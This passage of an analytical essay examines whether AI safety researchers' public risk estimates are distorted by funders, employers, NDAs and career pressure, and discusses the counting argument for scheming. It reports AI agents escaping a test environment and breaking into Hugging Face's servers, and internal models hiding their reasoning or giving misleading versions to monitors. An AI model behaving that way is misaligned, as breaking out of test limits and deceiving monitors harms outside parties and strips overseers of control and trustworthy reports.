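*Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticised the methods and assumptions of existential risk researchers and argued that a narrow group should not decide for everyone else which risks matter. In an account of how colleagues received the drafts, Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the work. They said that some readers disagreed respectfully and improved the paper, but that others, often senior scholars, tried to stop them from publishing it, largely out of fear that it would offend the field's main funders.

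Cremer and Kemp saw people try to stop them and heard their reasons. They did not see a funder punish anyone, and they said they didn't know whether the fears were justified. This matters less for conformity pressure because, in Kuran's account, people stay silent based on what they expect to happen. Researchers can therefore withhold criticism that a donor would happily have funded, if they believe the donor would not.

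It is harder to tell whether any of this pushes risk estimates up. The paper attacked a way of studying catastrophe and the influence of wealthy donors, and a researcher can think AI risk is 1% without attacking either. But a low estimate implies that donors have been spending a lot of money on a small problem, and she may expect them to dislike hearing that too.

*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous essay, appeared in 2023, about two months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the biggest donors to effective altruism. Its writers thought many people in the movement agreed with much of the essay but kept quiet to protect their careers, access to events and chances of funding. The writers gave the same reason for staying anonymous. They also thought the movement welcomed criticism that called for small adjustments but resisted criticism of its foundations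 or its sources of money.

The writers' anonymity is decent evidence that they were afraid. It is much weaker evidence that many others silently agree with them, because people who say nothing can't be counted and dissenters like to think they have silent support. Most of the essay was about how effective altruism governs itself and spends its money, so even if many people did silently agree, they might have been keeping quiet about donors rather than about the size of AI risk.

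### A survey of 59 leaders

The safety community's risk estimates are high. In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

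The question didn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10% and added that permanent disempowerment, which they thought much more likely, might not be bad. So the 25% median isn't an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone.

It is also weak evidence about pressure. The organisers published only the answers of people who consented, and those who refused may have had the most embarrassing estimates, whether low or high. The respondents were about to spend several days together, and they were answering the people who had invited them, much as respondents to Bensinger's survey were answering a known pessimist. A leader who thought the risk was 1% might have worried about not being invited the next year. Finally, there are no estimates from the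 same people for a different audience, so we can't tell whether they would have answered differently.

The spread of the answers counts against a strong pull that affects everyone. If everyone in the group bent their answer halfway toward a shared norm of 25%, someone who said 14% would believe 3%, and someone who said 50% would believe 75%. A quarter of these leaders would then privately put the risk at 3% or less and another quarter at 75% or more, which would be a surprising split among people at one meeting. A weaker pull, or one that affects only some of the members, would be much harder to detect from the answers.

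The leaders' spending preferences also fit poorly with the simple story. On a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"), they gave work on takeover by misaligned AI an average of −0.14, a slight lean toward spending less. They gave +0.78 to work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example in a permanent authoritarian state. If standing in the community depended on emphasizing the danger of misaligned AI, we would expect work on that danger to have the higher score.

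A critic explained this, too, by saying that high-status people had written widely read memos in favour of the seizure-of-power agenda, and that the organisers had put such memos on the reading list before the meeting. To him the exercise looked like an echo chamber, where organisers invite people who mostly agree, give them essays by the group's central figures, and then announce that leaders agree. He guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos came first. Data on whether each person read the memos before answering would help settle this, but the organiser didn't have all of it.

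### Alex Turner's change of view

Alex Turner is a useful test case because he criticised the standard arguments from inside the field and later gave a very high estimate of the risk. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he said that he had stopped giving weight to several arguments for doom and had become more optimistic.

Turner's main target was the counting argument for scheming, which is when an AI behaves well in training while planning to pursue its own goals later. According to this argument, an AI that sincerely does what its developers want needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer could have almost any goal, because it will behave well for now whatever that goal is. There are therefore more possible schemers than sincere systems, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner, quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, replied that the same reasoning gives a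 false prediction about ordinary neural networks. There are vastly more ways to get the training examples right and fail on everything else than to get everything right, so networks should nearly always fail on new examples. But a network trained on a sample of four-digit sums learns to do other sums. Turner concluded that counting possible systems provides practically no evidence about scheming.

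He had believed a good deal of this himself. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking because of a common idea in the field, that training an AI with rewards makes it want reward. He had absorbed the idea sincerely, and he had to rebuild much of his view of alignment to get rid of it. He didn't describe any pressure to say things he doubted.

On 23 October 2026, Turner told a summit in New Delhi that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026). He called this an intuitive judgment based on his experience in AI safety, not the output of a model. The month before, he had given roughly the same odds of an AI takeover in *The Guardian*, though he set no time limit in that passage.

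These may be quite different claims. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, has guessed that an AI takeover would lead to literal human extinction about 25% of the time. On that guess, a one-in-three chance of takeover means about an 8% chance of extinction. Either Turner thinks takeover nearly always kills everyone, or he used one number for two different outcomes. He gave no probability in 2024, so nobody can say how much his view has changed.

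The record fits well with the idea that Turner was persuaded to worry more. His 2024 essay was about language models and excluded systems that people purposely train to be agentic and autonomous. He listed AI agents carrying out large projects among his worries. When a reader asked about training a powerful AI for a very long time to achieve outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency". Companies have since trained models to work as agents, so he could still believe everything he wrote in 2024 and be much more worried now. EconoTimes reported that in New Delhi he connected the need for more safety work with the difficulty of understanding increasingly capable and autonomous systems.

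Conformity could also explain Turner's new estimate. He had changed jobs as well, and *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he fought the company's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside before he resigned. A former lab researcher who puts the risk at one in three gets a hearing at summits and in newspapers, and he has less to gain from explaining that the arguments for doom are weak. His figure is also close to what respected colleagues say. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, has put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. People can easily shift an intuitive estimate toward the numbers they keep hearing without noticing.

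Turner's 2024 exclusion makes it somewhat more likely that he was persuaded, since he had said in advance which kind of AI would worry him. But it doesn't explain why his estimate is as high as one in three within ten years, because in the same reply he said it wasn't obvious that even this kind of training leads to doom by default. His break with Google shows he was willing to fight a powerful employer, so he may also be willing to defy his friends, but many of them probably supported him in that fight.

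### Room for dissent

The most common reply to these critics is that people join the safety community because they are already worried. The organisers of the leaders' survey said this about their own sample. If worried people join and unworried people don't, that can explain a median of 25% without any pressure. But people's reasons for leaving also matter. A researcher who quits because she finds the arguments weak is an example of selection, while one who quits because funders keep rejecting her sceptical proposals has felt the pressure that the critics describe, even though she never misreported an estimate.

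People in the safety community also disagree openly and often bluntly. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), whose organisation surveys AI researchers about risk, looked for gaps in the standard argument. One was that "goal-directed" can mean several things. Economic pressure may favour AI that is goal-directed in some sense, but such AI won't necessarily have the zealous drive to control the universe that makes most goals dangerous. When Belrose and Pope published their own essay against the counting argument, Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that his counting arguments had never taken the form they attacked. Turner then added a note to his essay disputing Hubinger's reply.

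Such criticism did not make its authors outcasts either. Turner wrote his essay for a retreat and thanked the people there for dozens of interesting conversations. LessWrong (Curated & Popular), a podcast that narrates posts that editors pick or readers rate highly, recorded it. One reader nominated Taylor's essay as among the best of 2019, while saying that it didn't support its hypothesis very well. Another, who had argued strongly against parts of it, credited it with starting months of work on norms for honest discussion.

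All of these dissenters were still quite worried, however. In 2024 Turner still feared state misuse of AI and the concentration of power, and wanted developers to test their models for scheming. Sempere's estimate of 10% would alarm most people. His teammate noted that even Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, at the sceptical end of the community, thought AI was a very big deal. So the community clearly rewards some people for refuting an argument for high risk, but it's less clear that it would reward someone for concluding that the risk is 0.1% and the money should go elsewhere. A few well-funded safety researchers openly saying that would be better evidence of the community's tolerance than a large number of popular critiques.

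Testimony from people who hide their optimism would be good evidence that the safety community pulls statements toward alarm. But it is hard to find a public account from 2025 or 2026 in which a safety researcher admits to thinking the risk is small while quoting a larger number at work. Researchers who still need grants have a reason not to write one. People who have left the field have much less to lose, so if the practice were common, some of them would probably have described it by now. The co-founder of the rationality workshops did speak out after leaving, but about frightening other people, not about overstating a personal estimate.

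## The case that employers keep researchers quiet

A funder or conference reviewer can refuse to help a researcher, but her employer can also block her paper, take back her shares, sue her for talking or dismiss her. Critics of the frontier labs argue that these powers make staff sound calmer about risk in public than they are in private, or keep them silent.

### Papers that need approval

Researchers at large companies usually need permission to publish. In December 2020 Reuters reported, from internal documents and interviews with staff, that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race or political affiliation. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers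 who had written a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video on a site like YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they didn't have to hide from the real challenges. A draft had mentioned YouTube, and the researchers later removed every reference to Google's products.

In December 2020, four Google researchers told Reuters they thought the company was starting to interfere with studies of technology's harms. One was Margaret Mitchell, who led an AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left that month after Google objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing work to reduce them, and that the company was improving its review process. In February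 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. That month its research managers also promised staff a clearer review process by the middle of the year.

In December 2025 Wired reported a similar complaint about OpenAI's economic research. Four people close to the matter said the company had become more guarded about publishing findings that AI might harm the economy. At least two economic researchers had left, partly for that reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff afterwards that OpenAI should still talk about hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the economists did rigorous work and that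 the company had widened the team's scope.

The research at both companies concerned present or commercial harms, such as bias and lost jobs. It is hard to find a documented case of a lab telling a researcher to publish a lower probability of extinction. An employer that tolerates remarks about extinction may still object to evidence of falling wages, which customers and legislators can act on soon.

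Pre-publication review also makes a paper a poor guide to what its authors believe. If a manager cuts a paragraph, readers see only the milder paper. Authors who expect the cut may never write the paragraph, and then even the internal documents that Reuters obtained would not show the pressure.

### Shares and the promise not to criticise

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee with the 70% estimate, refused. He told *The New York Times* that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

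Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in the documents and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within days OpenAI dropped the promise not to criticize the company from its exit documents, told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides.

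Altman's reply may well be true, but the threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. A departing employee who reads that she may lose $1.7 million has reason to stay quiet even if nobody has lost money before. The promise not to criticize OpenAI also makes it harder to test for employer pressure by listening to people after they leave. Before May 2024, a former employee who said nothing critical might have been content or might have signed. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because signers had also promised to keep the promise secret.

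Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that using them conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The other two had left it. Of the seven named signers, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind listed a frontier lab as his current employer, and he said publicly that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before.

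Fear of an employer would produce this pattern, but 13 people are too few to show how common that fear was. The four OpenAI staff withheld their names less than two weeks after their company dropped the equity threat, so either they didn't trust the change or they feared something else.

The signers asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted protection for employees who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff.

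### Confidentiality and the firings of October 2026

Every lab has good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could copy a training method, and a criminal could exploit a description of a model's weaknesses. But much of the evidence about risk is confidential too.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three employees. They were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the preceding weeks. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) that Balesni wrote on 10 September that he worked at OpenAI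 and thought AI more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three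 wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The timing makes retaliation for their posts plausible, but other OpenAI staff said similar things. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, called for the industry to slow down, and Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer there, said on video that we might all die. Neither appears in the reports of the firings. The three fired researchers had also been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). OpenAI might therefore have tolerated their estimates but objected to their dealings with outsiders. That would fit both the company's account and Balesni's,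 since he counted outside access as part of safety.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers after removing sensitive material. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, but OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. In both disputes the company held most of the evidence, and outsiders had to decide whose account to believe.

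The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. This could be true even if everything OpenAI said was accurate. An employee who wants to post her 10% risk estimate can't read the investigation, but she can see that three people who posted such things are gone. If she isn't sure what is allowed, she has reason to be much more cautious than the rules may require.

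Secrecy also makes a researcher's stated estimate harder for listeners to judge. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack was much larger and more severe than OpenAI had first indicated, with about 700 agents following one that led the break-in. Outside researchers also found other incidents that they say OpenAI had known about and kept quiet. An employee who knew all this in July probably could not have cited it in public, so her listeners would have had little basis for judging her estimate except her job title.

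### Careers

Unlike contracts and firings, ordinary career worries mostly leave no records, and much of the evidence about them comes from what employees say their company admires. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected video testimonials from current and former researchers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report, describes their complaint that labs celebrated the people who built new models more than those who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said the company had become more siloed and that shaping the technology's direction had been getting harder.

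A researcher who notices whom the company celebrates may share her doubts only in private. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google told *The New York Times* that many AI workers had been using internal channels, encrypted chats and private dinners to organise efforts to raise awareness of the risks, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Some were urging their own executives to pause development. The encrypted chats suggest that they worried about being monitored. But people planning to lobby their bosses also have a tactical reason for privacy, as a union does before a vote.

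The best researchers have a good deal of protection. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) describes a small group with such scarce skills that some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They also get favourable vesting schedules and largely free rein to post on X. Researchers have changed their employers' decisions too. After some openly criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman scrapped plans to give it another $25 million. Staff also say they helped push OpenAI toward working with state lawmakers on regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson called the internal debate "a good thing" but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy.

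In the opening formula, a researcher like this has a low k, because the company would lose more than she would if they parted. A second-year recruit whose visa depends on the job doesn't have that bargaining power. If star researchers dominate the record of public dissent, it will make labs look more tolerant than most of their staff find them. TechSpot reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said senior employees were more worried about extinction in the next few years. If he is right, the people most free to voice alarm are also the most worried, and we can't infer junior staff's views from theirs.

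### What people say after they leave

When a researcher resigns, her employer stops being one of her audiences but the others remain, so a change in her public statements might show what the employer had been suppressing. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google seems at first to be a clear example. In March 2023, while he was still at Google, a CBS interviewer asked him about the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He said it was "not inconceivable" and did not elaborate. He resigned at the start of May, aged 75, and began warning about the danger in many interviews.

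*The New York Times* implied that Hinton had left Google in order to criticise it. Hinton corrected this, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He described no threat or order to keep quiet. If he held back out of respect for the company, he was not under conformity pressure, just as a pessimist who holds back to avoid causing a panic is not.

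Hinton was also changing his mind about AI that year, so his statements in March and May may differ partly because his own estimate had risen. Pressure from Google also can't explain why he was still usually quoting 10–20%, instead of his own higher figure, a year after he left.

Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, the same month as Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Leike wrote when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He had already put the risk at 10–90% while at OpenAI, a range wide enough to include most pessimists' estimates, so leaving seems to have freed him to criticise the company more than to give an estimate.

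Jacob Coxon's evidence is mainly about other people. In a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. He is less useful as a before-and-after case than the attention he received would suggest, because the news reports of his resignation give no earlier public estimate of his to compare with what he said afterwards.

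This is a direct claim that insiders understate the risk, from someone who had spent three years among them. But Coxon describes the press and its readers as the audience, not employers. An executive who wants to sound sensible may be trying to avoid being called a crackpot prophet, which has little to do with how her company would react. She may also be choosing softer words for the same estimate, as the leaders who talked to Axios about pathogens did. Coxon gave no private and public numbers to compare, so we can't tell whether executives lower their estimates in public or only soften their wording.

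A former Anthropic researcher told the BBC that some colleagues were making fallback plans, including thinking about buying rural property in case of instability, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). An actual purchase would be good evidence of sincere fear, because people rarely buy property just to make their public statements more convincing. Thinking about buying is weaker evidence, and rural property protects its owner much better against riots or a collapsed power grid than against extinction.

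Other sources support the broad claim that staff were worried in private. *The New York Times* saw messages in an Anthropic group chat in which one employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying, and another welcomed his doing so. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions conversations with dozens of people inside the labs, who had sounded increasingly spooked over several months. But employees in a company group chat are also writing for an audience. Anthropic recruits from the safety community, so playing down the danger in the chat that day might have taken more courage than expressing worry.

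Coxon, who worked at both companies, said many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed that no one else would act responsibly if they stopped. If that is accurate, some calm statements from OpenAI staff reflected how they felt. Stanciuc notes that Coxon didn't call either company's safety work fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

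Several current employees backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger added to his 10% estimate that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to The Peak, Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind expressed concern that AI might wipe out humanity. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* notes that Julie Steele called for a slowdown in a personal capacity, which lets an employee speak without committing her company.

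Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered NPR's requests for comment, and Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that neither had immediately responded to the Associated Press. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that month urging the industry to slow down, and Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, quickly agreed. The sharpest dismissals came from other companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, reportedly rejected Coxon's warning outright, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face compared asking him about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

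The size of the public reaction doesn't show how much Coxon revealed, because he spoke to people who were already uneasy. Fortune (2026) compares his exit with those of Leike and Sutskever in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, and points out that public opinion had turned against AI data centres in between.

Researchers who leave may differ from those who stay, so their statements may not show what current employees are holding back. Press coverage adds to this selection bias, because someone who leaves to found a start-up or have a baby usually gives no interview about extinction. Comparing each leaver's statements from before and after she left avoids part of the problem. But it doesn't show whether she speaks differently because the pressure is gone or because she changed her mind, and a change of mind is often why people leave.

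### Speaking up without leaving

Some current lab employees state high risk estimates under their own names, which is the best evidence against a strong version of the case. Neel Nanda is the clearest example, because he has spoken twice as a DeepMind employee. He signed the *Right to Warn* letter in 2024, and in September 2026 he said in a Palisade video that he believed there was at least a 10% chance of AI leading to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". If DeepMind punished such statements severely, he would be unlikely to keep making them. More than 1,000 lab employees also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in the summer of 2026.

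However, Nanda and Hubinger both lead safety research, so worrying about AI is part of their job. An engineer who trains the models, or a manager who sells them, might risk more by saying the same thing. Being free to say 10% also doesn't prove that a person believes it. Someone who privately thinks the risk is 40% could say 10% because colleagues have already made that figure respectable, and outsiders would think she was being frank.

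One recent report of private worry concerns a risk narrower than extinction. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

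OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it is a small number compared with the staff of two large companies, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. "Many employees" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, not a count. People who are worried also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who think the models are fine. Still, the report shows that concern went well beyond one or two dissidents, and that those who were concerned wanted to stay anonymous.

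The sources may have wanted anonymity mainly because of the facts they were passing on, rather than to hide their opinions. Hubinger had already written under his own name that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He had not described how unreleased models behaved in internal tests, which a confidentiality agreement would normally cover. By late 2026, lab employees, at least senior ones, could apparently state an alarming probability in public at modest risk to their jobs, but they took a much larger risk if they gave the evidence behind it.

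### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers part of that evidence. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to stop them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

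SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than what *Right to Warn* called for. It applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably wouldn't cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the authorities. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or to nonprofits such as METR.

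Suppose the researcher described at the beginning works on safety testing and has seen a model hide its reasoning from its monitors. If she reasonably believes this poses a danger of the kind SB 53 defines, she can take the test results to the attorney general, and her employer may not fire her for it. The act doesn't protect her if she takes them to Axios. It also doesn't protect her if she posts "10%" on X, because an estimate alone contains no information about what the company has done.

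## The case that employers gain from alarm

An employer may prefer to let a researcher talk about AI risk even when it could silence her. Many critics of the frontier labs think these companies profit when their own staff say AI could kill everyone. They argue that such warnings make the product sound powerful, give lawmakers a reason to write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

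If employers gain from alarm, the employer's norm in the simple model lies above what the researcher believes, so bending toward it produces a positive gap. But the company can also make the public message more alarming through selection, by sending a more worried colleague to the television studio, without changing anyone's answer.

### Marketing, regulation and distraction

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, made the argument about regulation in October 2023, when he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were attempting regulatory capture. Regulatory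 capture means bending an industry's rules to suit the companies already in it.

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a language-model paper that Google had objected to replied that dwelling on an imagined apocalypse was dangerous. They argued that it distracted from what companies were already doing, which was exploiting workers and taking people's data. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, objected to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that year on similar grounds.

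Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary chatbot errors, and that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Quartz also saw marketing in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which it read as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment.

These arguments predict different behaviour, though people often treat them as one. If extinction talk is good advertising, nearly everyone who sells AI should use it, especially when looking for investors. If it is a way to burden rivals, only the leading companies should use it, and they should support strict bills. If it distracts from present harm, the companies with the most harm to answer for should use it most.

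### Which executives warned

At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Only one of their current leaders, Elon Musk, had explicitly said that AI could wipe out humanity.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and in 2023 he said AI was more likely to save us than destroy us. When asked about extinction on breakfast television, Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning when he told an interviewer that humanity could at some point lose control of the technology.

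This fits the marketing argument poorly. All these companies sold AI, or the chips and cloud computing behind it. Nvidia's value rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, under a chief executive who said he had never worried about the technology.

The distraction argument fits Meta even less well. The company has faced years of complaints about what its products do to teenagers and elections, so Mark Zuckerberg had good reason to change the subject to extinction. Yet in 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, and brought Facebook researchers, including LeCun, to help. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Meta also gave away its models for others to build on, so strict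 rules threatened its business. LeCun may have been right when he later accused rivals of spreading fear, but his own employer wanted less alarm.

A defender of the marketing argument could reply that start-ups, unlike giants, need the publicity. Altman's record fits this reply fairly well. In February 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI later that year. By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. A cynic would say he used fear to attract money and engineers, then dropped it when it became a nuisance.

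But Altman may also have changed his mind, or grown more guarded as investors, lawyers and regulators began listening to him. He wrote his 2015 post before OpenAI existed, and Shane Legg gave his "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, so neither had an AI product to advertise. In 2023, an employee of one of the leading companies, who had discussed the matter privately with most of the people involved, said their concern was usually genuine. But an employee has reason to defend the companies, and people who are sincerely concerned can still enjoy the publicity.

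By 2026 the most valuable AI start-ups were warning loudly about AI's risks, and some of their backers wanted them to stop. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Baker thought this hostility was increasing opposition to data centres and making business harder. Amodei answered that the public distrusts AI mainly because companies haven't delivered on promises such as curing cancer.

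If Baker is right, the warnings cost Anthropic money, which makes them more believable. Amodei's own answer implies that they cost less, which would make them weaker evidence of his sincerity.

Baker's complaint doesn't apply to another version of the marketing argument, in which a company can frighten people about AI in general and then offer itself as the careful supplier. When a departing researcher accused Anthropic in September 2026 of gambling with lives, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Safeguards matter more to customers who think AI is dangerous, so Anthropic has a reason to welcome alarm. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone, doesn't have that reason.

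### Whom the rules would burden

The regulation argument is stronger, because the labs that warn about risk do ask for rules. In July 2026 Axios reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed on a rough approach to regulation, while the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI". David Sacks, who used to lead the administration's AI policy, accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

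Amodei says Anthropic tries to do the opposite. He told his critics on X that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only cutting-edge models. The exemptions are easier to check than a motive. A rule that starts at $500 million in revenue does not apply to a start-up with $100 million, but it may still burden a rival almost as large as Anthropic, or a developer that releases a cutting-edge model for anyone to run. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya complained that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source and for concentrating power in Anthropic.

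The companies have opposed or tried to weaken some AI rules, which doesn't fit a simple plan to crush small rivals with heavy regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Anthropic refused to back SB 1047 until legislators had removed key provisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

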